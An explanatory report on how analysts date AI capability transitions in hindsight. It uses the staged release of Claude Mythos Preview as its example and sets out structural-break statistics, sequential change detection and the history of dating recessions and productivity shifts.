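# Dating an AI Capability Transition in Hindsight

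## What does it mean to put a date on an AI threshold?

A capability transition is a lasting change in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, or in how fast their abilities grow, that is large enough to matter outside the laboratory. To judge what such a change caused, or whether a warning of it came in time, analysts need to know when it happened. They cannot measure the date directly, so they infer it from markers, which are data series that move with the capability, such as test scores, the computing power used in training, counts of software flaws, productivity statistics and payrolls. They also have to decide what counts as crossing the threshold and which point in the capability's history to use as the date. Those decisions can shift the date by months, and sometimes by decades.

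Most of these systems are large language models. They learn from huge amounts of text, and then from practice on tasks, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Their makers find out what they can do by testing them.

### Levels and rates

A threshold is a stated level or rate whose crossing counts as the transition. A level threshold is crossed when AI can do a particular thing, and a rate threshold when progress reaches a particular pace, such as twice the earlier one. One of Anthropic's safety rules uses both. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the rule applies once AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or once automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace.

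A threshold for the level of ability and a threshold for its rate of growth can give different dates in the same data. Suppose an index of ability starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year, and the pace doubles after two years. The index crosses the rate threshold at year two. It crosses a level threshold of 150 a year and a half later, because it has reached 120 when the pace doubles and needs another 30 points at 20 a year. If the pace had never changed, the index would still have reached 150 at year five, without crossing any rate threshold.

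Dating a change of pace also takes different evidence from dating a level of capability. One convincing demonstration can settle whether AI has reached a given level, but a change of pace can be identified only by comparing progress before and after it. The faster progress therefore has to continue for a while before anyone can say when it began.

Many processes have no sharp transition. If the length of job that a model can finish doubles every seven months, no single month stands out. An analyst can choose a threshold of eight hours and accurately report the month in which the curve crosses it, but the date depends on that choice. A threshold of four hours would have given a date seven months earlier.

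Drawing such a line requires a scale that works over the long run. Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) eventually saturate, meaning that the top scores bunch near the maximum and no longer tell the best models apart. To avoid this, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI uses models tested on more than one benchmark to work out how hard each benchmark is, then places every model on a single scale. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. The paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho and colleagues, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations. Anthropic runs its own version, the AECI, on mostly internal tests, and its numbers do not match the public ones.

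The time horizon measures an AI model's ability by how long tasks take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

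Pretraining loss measures, without using any tasks, how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. A base model is the model produced by the first and largest stage of training. The loss on each fragment of text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that fragment coming next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3. Researchers average the loss over a long text, and a lower average means better predictions. They also call this average log-perplexity.

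### One capability, several dates

Even with an agreed threshold and a good scale, "when could AI do this?" has more than one correct answer, because a capability can pass through several stages. It is latent once a trained model has it, whether or not anyone knows. Later, someone gets the model to demonstrate it. The developer's staff may use it before any customer does. Then the developer releases it, many people use it, and eventually it affects the economy. The order can vary, and a capability can stall at any stage.

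Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is unusually well documented. Its most striking ability was in computer security, where it could find flaws in software and write exploits, the programs that use those flaws to break in. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this. The skill emerged with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so nobody has published the day it first appeared. The Anthropic document mentions only that early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities.

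The first firm date is 24 February, when Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff after a 24-hour review, the first such review it had held before internal use. Most of the work of drawing out the model's capabilities seems to have come after that. On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues described what they had found "over the past month". Their method was simple. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model in a paragraph to find a security hole, and ran many copies in parallel on different files. In one comparison, they had models write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

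The latent date is hard to recover because a model can fail a test of an ability it has. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, the model has to make code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and returns their results) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speed-up with forty, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from below the eight-hour mark to above the forty-hour mark.

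Release was just as spread out. Eleven named launch partners and more than 40 other organisations got access on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June. The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, the date of Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The announcement came six weeks after internal use began, and general release came fifteen weeks after.

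But the June model, Claude Fable 5, was a different model, with safeguards that passed any request they detected as being about cybersecurity to a less capable model, as Anthropic explained at the launch. The public therefore got Mythos-class coding ability but not Mythos-class hacking ability. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the new models, and Anthropic cut off all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the day access returned. In October, Anthropic was still offering the hacking ability that had caused the alarm through tiers of access for qualifying security professionals. So 9 June is the right release date for the model class, but not for that ability.

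The name "Mythos Preview" covered more than one version of the model. METR measured the time horizon of a version from February or March, while Anthropic's AECI figure is for the April launch version. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that this confused readers who compared the two results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a substantial gap between the versions on some security tests. A record built from release dates would also leave out models that are never released. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos.

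Which date to use depends on the question. The start of internal use is the right date for judging whether a developer's own precautions came in time, since an unreliable model can do damage inside the company from that day on. That date is too early for working out when outsiders could have misused the ability.

### Why recognition comes late

A leading indicator changes before a transition, while a lagging indicator changes only after it. Holden Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* illustrates leading indicators with a pan of water. At 150°F the water isn't bubbling, but a thermometer that has climbed from 70° gives a fair idea of what will happen at 212°. His other example is reported COVID-19 infections in early 2020, which were few but growing exponentially while hospitals and schools still ran as usual. The same series can lead one event and lag another. Reported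 infections rose before hospitals became crowded, but after people had been infected.

Public disclosure of security flaws lags behind their discovery. By convention, researchers keep a new flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) therefore calls disclosed vulnerabilities "a lagging indicator" of what the models can do. By 22 May, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand severe flaws. In a separate scan of open-source software, Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers. Maintainers had patched 75 of those, and 65 had public advisories. A count of advisories that week would have missed most of the flaws already found.

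The recognition lag is the time between a transition and its public establishment. It has four parts, which a leaking water pipe can illustrate. A joint fails on 1 March, but the crack is small and the meter does not run noticeably faster until the middle of the month. This delay between a cause and its appearance in a given marker is the effect lag. The quarterly bill arrives on 20 April, three weeks after the end of the period it covers, and this wait for the first published figure is the publication lag. The water company had only estimated the reading, so in May it sends a corrected bill, which is a revision. The corrected figure is high, but guests at Easter could explain one high bill, so the household waits for the July bill before calling a plumber. This wait for enough data to tell a real change from noise is the detection delay.

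The parts of the delay overlap, so adding them up can overstate the total. For example, the correction to the household's first bill arrives while the household is still waiting for the second. The parts also have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Monthly billing would shorten the publication lag, but the crack would be just as small.

All four occurred with Mythos Preview. The effect lag depended on who owned the code. Companies using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far faster than the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code. The publication lag was six weeks, from internal use to announcement, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provided outside confirmation later. There were also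 revisions. Anthropic warned that some earlier scores on a security benchmark might no longer match, because its grading had marked successful answers as wrong. The detection delay had not ended. The model was above the company's earlier trend, but one point above a line may be a single jump or the start of a steeper line, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the change would last. The wait needed to find out depends on the size of the change relative to the noise and on how often new models appear.

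### The definition moves the date

Even perfect data would not settle all disagreement about dates, because people can define the threshold differently. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting one, and places Mythos Preview's major advance in exploitation. If the threshold is "AI can find real flaws in a major browser", the earlier Opus 4.6 had already met it. Carlini and colleagues had sent Firefox's developers 112 of its bug reports, and all of them proved genuine. Mythos Preview sets the date only if the threshold is "AI can reliably turn such flaws into break-ins".

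The gap between when AI can do something and when it is used to do it widens when the threshold is a whole job. Penetration testers, for example, break into a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. One way to date the threshold is by when AI could do this work. In outside trials that Anthropic summarises, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. But the network had no active defences, and the model failed on another simulation, of industrial control systems. Spring 2026 is therefore a defensible date for weakly defended office networks but too early for the job as a whole. Another way is to date the threshold by when AI does the work, measured perhaps by the share of paid testing that firms hand over to it. Mythos Preview could hardly have changed that share much in April, when about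 fifty organisations had access. Prices, contracts, legal liability and trust can keep it low long after AI is able to do the job.

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" sets a much higher bar: AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". Karnofsky narrows this to "PASTA", systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement. No result in computer security meets that definition. The definition also leaves the date unclear. Suppose one system could remake the economy over ten years with no further progress in AI, and its successor, arriving a year later, could do it in one year. The first system is already "powerful enough", though most of the change would come from the second. Karnofsky doesn't expect a chart to settle such matters, because experts would argue over what to put on its vertical axis.

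A 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues shows how much the wording of a question can change the forecast date. Asked when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents gave a median of about 2061. A random subset was asked instead when all occupations would be fully automatable, and gave a median of about 2138. The two conditions sound nearly the same, and both concern what machines could do, not what employers would choose. Karnofsky, discussing the survey, concludes that the researchers were not thinking very hard. The word "occupation" might bring to mind things that "task" does not, such as a patient who wants a human doctor, but this would not explain the answers on AI research. AI research is plainly one of the tasks in the first question, yet the median for automating it was about 2104, some four decades later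 than the median for all tasks.

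## How is a break in a trend dated, and how long must analysts wait?

After agreeing on a threshold, analysts still have to find the crossing in noisy data. For a rate threshold, they look for a break, a point where a series changes its level or slope. They can search a complete series for the most likely break date, but while data are still arriving, they have to judge whether a break has already happened. Both the date and the judgment depend mostly on how large the change is compared with the ordinary scatter of the data.

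Suppose, as an example for all the steps, that labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) has grown by 1.5% a year on average, and AI raises that by 1 percentage point, to 2.5%. Assume also that annualised quarterly growth rates have a standard deviation, σ, of 2.7 points, so roughly two quarters in three fall within 2.7 points of the average. This is plausible, since van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, found a standard deviation for Canada of 3.6 points before volatility fell around 1987 and 1.7 points afterwards. A second case, with a rise of 3 points to 4.5%, will show how the answers change when the break is large.

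### Searching for the date

Steady growth is a straight line on a chart of the logarithm of productivity, and a rise in the growth rate bends the line upwards. The same change is easier to work with on a chart of growth rates, where it is a step from one flat line to a higher one.

To date a break in a trend, an analyst runs a two-segment regression, which *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) sets out for economists. The analyst picks a candidate quarter and computes average growth before and after it. The analyst then takes the difference between each quarter's growth and the average for its segment, squares these differences, and adds them up. After repeating this for every candidate quarter, the analyst chooses the one with the smallest total. To date a bend in a line, the analyst follows the same steps but fits two sloping lines instead of computing two averages.

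A plot of the totals against the candidate dates shows how precisely the data locate the break. Using US GDP from 1960 to 2011, Hansen found a sharp V at 1983 when dating a fall in the volatility of growth. When he dated a change in an equation that forecasts growth, the lowest point was at the end of 1980, but the minimum was poorly defined, which is consistent with a weak break or none.

Some quarter always has the smallest total, even in a series that never changed or that bent gradually over a decade. The analyst therefore compares the two-segment fit with a single average for the whole period. Let S₀ be the sum of squared misses around the single average, S₁ the sum around the two averages, and n the number of quarters. The usual measure of the improvement is

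F = (S₀ − S₁) / (S₁ / (n − 2))

If the best break date falls exactly in the middle of fifty years of data (200 quarters) and the estimated rise is exactly 1 point, F is 6.9. If growth had never changed and the analyst had chosen the date before looking at the data, F would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the break looks real by that standard.

### Testing a date that came from the data

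But the analyst picked the date because it gave the highest F. A search over 200 quarters that leaves out the first and last 15% tests about 140 candidate dates, and each could produce a high F by chance. The tests overlap heavily, since moving the date by one quarter changes little, but a high F is still much more likely to turn up by chance among all of them than in a single test.

The remedy is to compare the highest F with a stricter cut-off. In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed testing at the best-fitting date, and in 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how high chance alone tends to push the result, as Casini and Perron (2018) recount in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. When only one quantity can change and the search leaves out 15% of the series at each end, the 5% cut-off is 8.68, according to the corrected table that Andrews (2003) published for *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural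 Change with Unknown Change Point*. The 10% cut-off is 7.12, so the example's 6.9 is not significant in the Quandt–Andrews test at either level. With the same rise and noise, F would reach 8.68 only once the series had about 127 quarters on each side of the break, or 63 years in all.

Even these cut-offs can be too lenient, because they are exact only for very long series. Hansen's GDP-forecasting equation had seven coefficients that could change, and its statistic of 27 just passed the 1% cut-off of 26.72. Hansen then simulated many series with no break, keeping the original explanatory data and the sizes of the original errors. About 11% of them produced a statistic at least as high, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

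A series may also have several breaks. A test for one break can miss a productivity boom that fades after ten years, because no single split separates the high-growth quarters from the low-growth ones. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method finds the best-fitting dates for each number of breaks. A series of 200 quarters contains only 20,100 possible segments, so a computer can score each one once and then assemble the best combination. Casini and Perron recommend first testing for any breaks, allowing up to about five, and then testing whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would. The cut-offs for both tests account for the search across many possible break dates.

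The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) handles the problem by adding a penalty of ln n for each quantity the analyst estimates from n observations. For 200 quarters, that is 5.3 per quantity. A break adds two quantities, the new average and the date, so it has to improve the fit by more than 10.6, where the improvement is n times the logarithm of S₀/S₁. In the example the improvement is 6.8, so the BIC favours the single average. An analyst who forgot to count the date would apply a penalty of only 5.3 and accept the break.

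The BIC makes it easy to compare many candidate curves, such as those Epoch AI has fitted to benchmark scores, but it doesn't let analysts set the rate of false breaks in advance. In simulations that Casini and Perron describe, step-by-step testing estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria such as the BIC did, although it sometimes stopped too early.

### How precise the date can be

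It is easier to show that a break happened than to date it. Moving the date s quarters away from the true one puts s quarters in the wrong segment. On average this raises the sum of squared misses by sδ², where δ is the size of the rise. But chance also moves the sum up or down, typically by about 2δσ√s. Close to the true date the chance effect is larger than the average increase, so a wrong date can easily fit better than the right one. The two are equal at s = 4σ²/δ², which is 29 quarters for the 1-point rise and about 3 for the 3-point rise.

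Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, derived the full distribution of the error in the date. For a simple step in independent noise, it leads to a 95% confidence interval of

estimated date ± 11σ²/δ² observations

and Hansen's table gives 7.7 in place of 11 for a 90% interval. At 95%, the 1-point rise has a half-width of 80 quarters. That is twenty years on either side, most of the fifty-year record. For the 3-point rise it is about nine quarters.

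The length of the series does not appear in this formula. Doubling the record from 200 quarters to 400, with the break still in the middle, would raise F from 6.9 to about 13.7 and turn a doubtful break into a firm one, but the interval for its date would still extend 80 quarters on either side. Later data improve the estimates of the two averages and the noise, but only the quarters near the break help to date it. Growth figures for 2040 could help to show that productivity sped up at some point in the 2020s, but they could hardly show whether it did so in 2025 or 2027.

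More frequent figures don't solve this either. If the random changes in productivity are independent from month to month, annualised monthly growth has three times the variance of annualised quarterly growth, so the half-width is about 240 months, still twenty years.

Analysts can date a break more precisely when they have several series that all break together. Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, simulated series of 100 observations with random shifts of up to one standard deviation in either direction. The median 95% interval for the break date was 39 observations long with one series and seven with ten. The method works best when the series share a break date and their noise is largely independent. Different markers of an AI transition may not share a break date, because the transition affects them after different lags.

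Even a wide interval may be too narrow when the break is small. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break in Linear Time Series Regressions*, checked how often Bai's 95% interval contains the true date. This depends on the ratio δ√n/σ, which rises with the size of the shift and the length of the record and falls with the noise. For a break in the middle of the series, the interval contained the true date 56% of the time at a ratio of 4, 86% at 8 and 94% at 16. The 1-point rise over 200 quarters has a ratio of 5.2, so its 95% interval would contain the true date less than 95% of the time. This is partly because the search favours dates at which chance exaggerates the shift, and overestimating δ makes the interval too narrow. The 3-point rise has a ratio of 15.7, which is large enough for the formula to work well.

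Elliott and Müller construct the confidence set differently. For each candidate date, the analyst allows for a break there and tests whether the data still contain a break at another date. If they do, the analyst rejects the candidate, assuming there was only one break. The remaining dates form the confidence set. Hansen applied both methods to the GDP-forecasting equation at the 90% level. Bai's method gave an interval from the second quarter of 1979 to the second quarter of 1982, and Elliott and Müller's gave one of thirty years, from the second quarter of 1981 to the second quarter of 2011. Hansen was unsure whether intervals like the second are too wide, and recommends calculating both.

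### Detecting a break as the data arrive

An analyst who wants to act on a break cannot wait for a long record on either side of it. The cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a standard method for live data. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. The analyst keeps a running score and announces a break when it reaches a threshold, b. Each new figure changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the figure would be under the new average, divided by how probable it would be under the old one. With normally distributed noise, the change is

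(δ/σ²) × (growth − midpoint of the two averages)

In the 1-point example, the midpoint is 2%. A quarter with 4% growth adds 0.27 to the score, and a quarter with no growth subtracts 0.27. The analyst resets the score to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so a weak decade before the break cannot offset strong growth after it.

The score tends to drift down towards zero before a break and rises by an average of D = δ²/2σ² a quarter afterwards. For the 1-point rise, D is only 0.07, while chance typically moves the score by 0.37 a quarter. A low threshold therefore catches a real rise sooner but produces more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner but would have set off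 a false alarm at observation 112.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no procedure gives the shortest average delay for every possible break date at a given rate of false alarms. Lorden instead compared procedures by their worst-case average delay. By that measure, a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal when the observations are independent and the analyst knows the distributions before and after the break. Under those conditions, the remaining worst-case delay comes from noise in the series, and no other rule could shorten it without raising the rate of false alarms.

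If A is the average time between false alarms, the standard approximation is

delay ≈ ln(A) / (δ²/2σ²)

If the analyst accepts one false alarm every 100 quarters (25 years), the logarithm term is 4.6. The formula then gives a delay of about 67 quarters for the 1-point rise and seven or eight for the 3-point rise.

But the formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare, and one every 25 years is too frequent for it. It sets the threshold at ln A. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives a looser relation, in which A is of the order of e^b, and for a small rise A can be many times larger than e^b. A lower threshold is then enough, and the score reaches it sooner. Closer figures come from treating the score as a continuous random movement with a steady drift:

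A = (e^b − b − 1)/D

average delay = (b − 1 + e^−b)/D

The second equation assumes the worst case, in which the score is zero when the break occurs. For the 1-point rise, a threshold of 2.3 is enough to limit false alarms to one per 100 quarters, and the average delay is about 21 quarters instead of 67. For the 3-point rise, the threshold is 4.2 and the average delay is about five quarters. The table lists these figures with the matching date intervals, all for σ = 2.7 points and one false alarm per 100 quarters.

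| Rise in annual growth | 95% interval for the date | Average delay, rare-alarm formula | Average delay, closer calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | ± 80 quarters | 67 quarters | 21 quarters |
| 2 points | ± 20 quarters | 17 quarters | 9 quarters |
| 3 points | ± 9 quarters | 7.5 quarters | 5 quarters |

An alarm for a 1-point rise comes after about five years, even though the interval for the date of the rise spans forty. It comes this early because it requires only that recent growth looks more like 2.5% than 1.5%, and the analyst accepts one false alarm every 25 years. If the analyst accepts only one every 250 years, the delay grows from 21 quarters to about 48.

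All these figures assume that growth steps up at once and stays up, the quarters are independent, and the noise is normal with a constant σ. The delays also assume that the analyst knows σ, the old average and the size of the rise in advance. In practice the analyst has to estimate them, and a gradual rise takes longer to detect. Correlation between quarters also makes the date less certain. If 30% of each quarter's deviation from the average tends to carry over into the next, the variance that matters for dating is 1.86 times as large, and the interval for the 3-point rise widens from ±9 quarters to about ±17. Publication lag and revisions add to the wait.

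### Why the end of a series is the least reliable part

An analyst in 2026 who asks whether AI has changed a trend is looking for a break near the end of the data, where these methods work worst. One year after the break, the average of the four new quarters has a standard error of 1.35 points, larger than the 1-point rise. After four years, the standard error is still 0.68 points.

This is why the Quandt–Andrews test leaves out the last 15% of the series. If a break comes at quarter 200, the test can consider that date only once the series reaches about 235 quarters, almost nine years later. Leaving out less produces more false breaks. Van Norden simulated monthly US productivity series of 652 observations with no break. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% found a break 5.9% of the time when it left out 15% at each end, and 8.6% when it left out 5%. Starting the series later shortens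 the excluded 15%, but a short series also produces more false breaks. With only ten years of monthly data, the test found false breaks about 9% of the time even when it left out 20% at each end, because too few observations lay beyond the last candidate date.

van Norden also studied a test meant for recent breaks, which compares the latest forecast errors with the errors in equally long stretches earlier in the record. In simulations with the calmer Canadian noise of 1.7 points, the test needed about five years to have an even chance of detecting a rise in annual growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. A rise from 1.4% to 2.8% took about six quarters. Even these waits are optimistic, since the simulated analyst tested the true break date and worked with data that nobody revised.

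When van Norden repeated the test on the actual Canadian figures, using each quarterly vintage from 1990 to 2009, the results changed from one vintage to the next. Most of the apparent breaks turned up during recessions, and the evidence for them tended to vanish abruptly as new data came in. Evidence for a break in early 1999 lasted until a major revision of GDP in May 2002 and then disappeared. More often, particularly in the 1990s, revised data showed strong evidence of breaks where the first figures had shown none.

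### A jump or a steeper slope

Near the end of a series, it is also hard to tell a lasting change in the growth rate from a single jump. Suppose productivity rises by an extra 2% in one quarter, perhaps because many firms adopt the same tool, and then grows at its old rate. Average annual growth over the two years that include the jump is 1 percentage point above the old average, just as it would be after a lasting 1-point rise. The two cases become easier to distinguish with time, because the jump adds only half a point to the average over four years and a fifth of a point over ten.

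A regression on the level of productivity can make such a jump look like a bend and give it the wrong date. If the analyst requires the trend lines before and after the break to meet, they cannot represent a jump. With a long, noise-free record before the jump and two years of data after it, the best-fitting bend comes a year before the jump and adds about 0.9 points to annual growth. A forecast along the steeper line moves steadily away from the actual series. With two more years of data, the best-fitting bend moves to two years before the jump, and the extra growth halves. Repeating the fit as data arrive is a useful check, because after a real change of slope both the date and the new slope would stay roughly the same.

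Analysts can also have the regression estimate a jump at the break together with the change of slope. Perron and Zhu (2005), in *Structural breaks with deterministic and stochastic trends*, analysed estimates with and without this jump term, for noise that dies away and for noise that accumulates. Accumulating noise makes the problem harder, because every chance movement is then a small permanent jump, and several in the same direction look like a slope. The jump term also has a drawback when there are only a few observations after the break, because a jump and a steeper slope can then fit almost equally well.

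Claude Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index raises the same difficulty. If the regression allows for a jump at that model, its score provides no evidence about the slope afterward, which can only be estimated from later models.

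## How well have earlier economic turning points been dated?

Economists have been dating turning points after the fact for about a century. Their record gives some idea of how long it might take to establish that an AI transition happened, and how far its date might move afterwards. They do best with US recessions, which a committee dates to the month in less than two years. Changes in productivity growth have taken several years to recognise. Historians' dates for the beginning of modern economic growth in England differ by almost two centuries.

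### Recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, published its first business-cycle dates in 1929. Since 1978 a committee of its economists has chosen the month of each peak, after which the economy shrinks, and of each trough, after which it recovers. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession is a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme reading on depth, spread or duration can partly make up for a weak reading on another of these criteria.

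The committee looks mainly at six monthly series: real personal income without government transfers, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, industrial production, and two measures of employment. It gives them no fixed weights. In *The business cycle dating process*, Robert Hall, who chaired the committee for 46 years, says the basic problem is that different indicators turn at different times. For example, the committee chose June 2009 as the trough, although payroll employment kept falling for another eight months.

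The table lists the committee's calls since 1990.

| Peak | Announced | Delay | Trough | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 months | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 months |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 months | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 months |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 months |
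| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 months |

Two of these four recessions were already over when the committee announced that they had begun, and a third was in its last month. The committee's calls in the early 1980s were faster on average, but in July 1981 it announced that a recession had ended a year earlier, and that same month turned out to be the next peak.

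Publication lag explains little of the delay, since most monthly figures come out within weeks. The committee waits for the standard data revisions and until it has no doubt that a turning point occurred. It has taken about twice as long to announce troughs as peaks, an average of 15 months against 7 since 1978, probably because a recovery has to last. If the economy shrinks again soon after an apparent trough, the committee has to decide whether a new recession has begun or the old one never ended, and it judges this mainly by how long and how strong the upturn was.

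A very large change shortens the wait. In 2020 activity fell so far and so widely that the committee called the peak in four months. The monthly employment survey covers the period around the 12th, so the March survey missed the collapse later that month. To fill the gap, the committee used weekly claims for unemployment insurance, to which it normally gives little weight. But the committee took fifteen months to call the trough of the same recession, although the trough came only two months after the peak.

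The committee's dates come late but have been stable, with none changed since 1978. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel writes in *What's in a Recession* that the committee would rather be definitive than fast, because plenty of other people already estimate the odds of a recession as it happens. The stability is weaker evidence that the dates are right than it may seem, because the committee applies its own definition and the US government publishes no rival chronology.

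Recessions are also an easy case, because growth turns into decline at a peak and most of the main economic series eventually change direction. When an economy's growth rate rises from 1.5% to 2.5% a year, there is no such reversal to look for.

### The productivity slowdown of the 1970s

US labour productivity grew at nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to about 1973, at about 1.5% until the mid-1990s, and then at nearly 3% again. Economists did not recognise either change until years after it happened.

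*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) is the best record of what economists believed at the time. It draws on forecasts that official bodies published in those years. In early 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the president, put trend productivity growth at 2.8%. It cut the figure to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Academic economists began to agree that growth had slowed only in the late 1970s.

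The delay probably did real damage. Many economists believe that policymakers expected the old growth rate to continue and so overestimated how much the economy could produce. They mistook the shortfall for idle capacity and set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

A better policy rule might not have helped. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) applied the Taylor rule to the 1970s. This formula sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce. With the figures available at the time, the formula gives much the same policy that the US Federal Reserve actually followed. On that evidence, the fault lay in the estimates of the economy's capacity, not in how policymakers responded to them.

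### The acceleration of the 1990s

In the 1990s the error was in the opposite direction. The table shows how the official estimate of a single year's growth changed, and what forecasters believed about the long-run trend at the time of each estimate. The figures were collected by Edge and colleagues. CBO stands for the Congressional Budget Office.

| Early in | Productivity growth in 1996, as then published | CBO's trend | CEA's trend | Average of professional forecasters |
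|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

In early 1997, productivity growth appeared from the statistics to be slowing. That year, the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1%, the same as the average of the previous 23 years.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule, a form of what statisticians call the Kalman filter, reproduces the forecasts closely. Each year the forecaster moves the estimated trend a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest growth figure:

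new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

The fraction is small because most yearly swings in productivity growth soon fade. If growth rises by 1 percentage point and stays there, a forecaster who follows this rule needs nearly six years to raise the estimate by half a point.

Data revisions made the problem worse, but a cautious forecaster would have lagged far behind the change in trend even with perfect data. With the revised data of February 2004, the rule would have raised the estimated trend only from 1.7% in 1995 to 1.9% in 2000.

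The forecasts jumped most in early 2000, after government statisticians had overhauled the national accounts. Part of that jump reflected the new methods rather than an acceleration, because the methods raised measured GDP growth and so gave forecasters a reason to expect faster growth. On their own, though, the new methods made the mid-1990s break look smaller, since they added 0.4 percentage points a year to growth for 1987–1994 and only 0.2 points for 1995–1998.

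### Dating the acceleration afterwards

In *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich (2003), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to do better by using more than one series. They started from growth theory, which predicts that output, pay and consumption, each measured per hour of work, should share a long-run trend. Their model assumes that this trend is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth regime and estimates the probability of each in every quarter, so the analyst doesn't have to supply the dates.

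Kahn and Rich found that productivity figures alone could not establish a switch to high growth. This is consistent with how noisy the figures were. Quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the standard 95% interval for the date of a 1.6-point rise, roughly the gap between the low-growth and high-growth regimes, would extend about 65 quarters on either side. When they included pay and consumption, the switch became fairly certain once the data reached the end of 1999. They later repeated the exercise on archived data in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006) and found that the signal was already clear in the figures available in August 1999. Most other economists were persuaded during the 2001 recession, when productivity growth held up although the boom had ended.

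The productivity acceleration of the 1990s still has no agreed date. The 2007 journal version places the switch in 1997. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied formal break tests to durable-goods manufacturing alone and found signs of an acceleration around the mid-1990s. In *The AI Moment*, Mary Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cites research on revised data in which productivity began to speed up before 1995. These economists used different series and methods, and their dates still differ by two years or more after a quarter-century of additional data.

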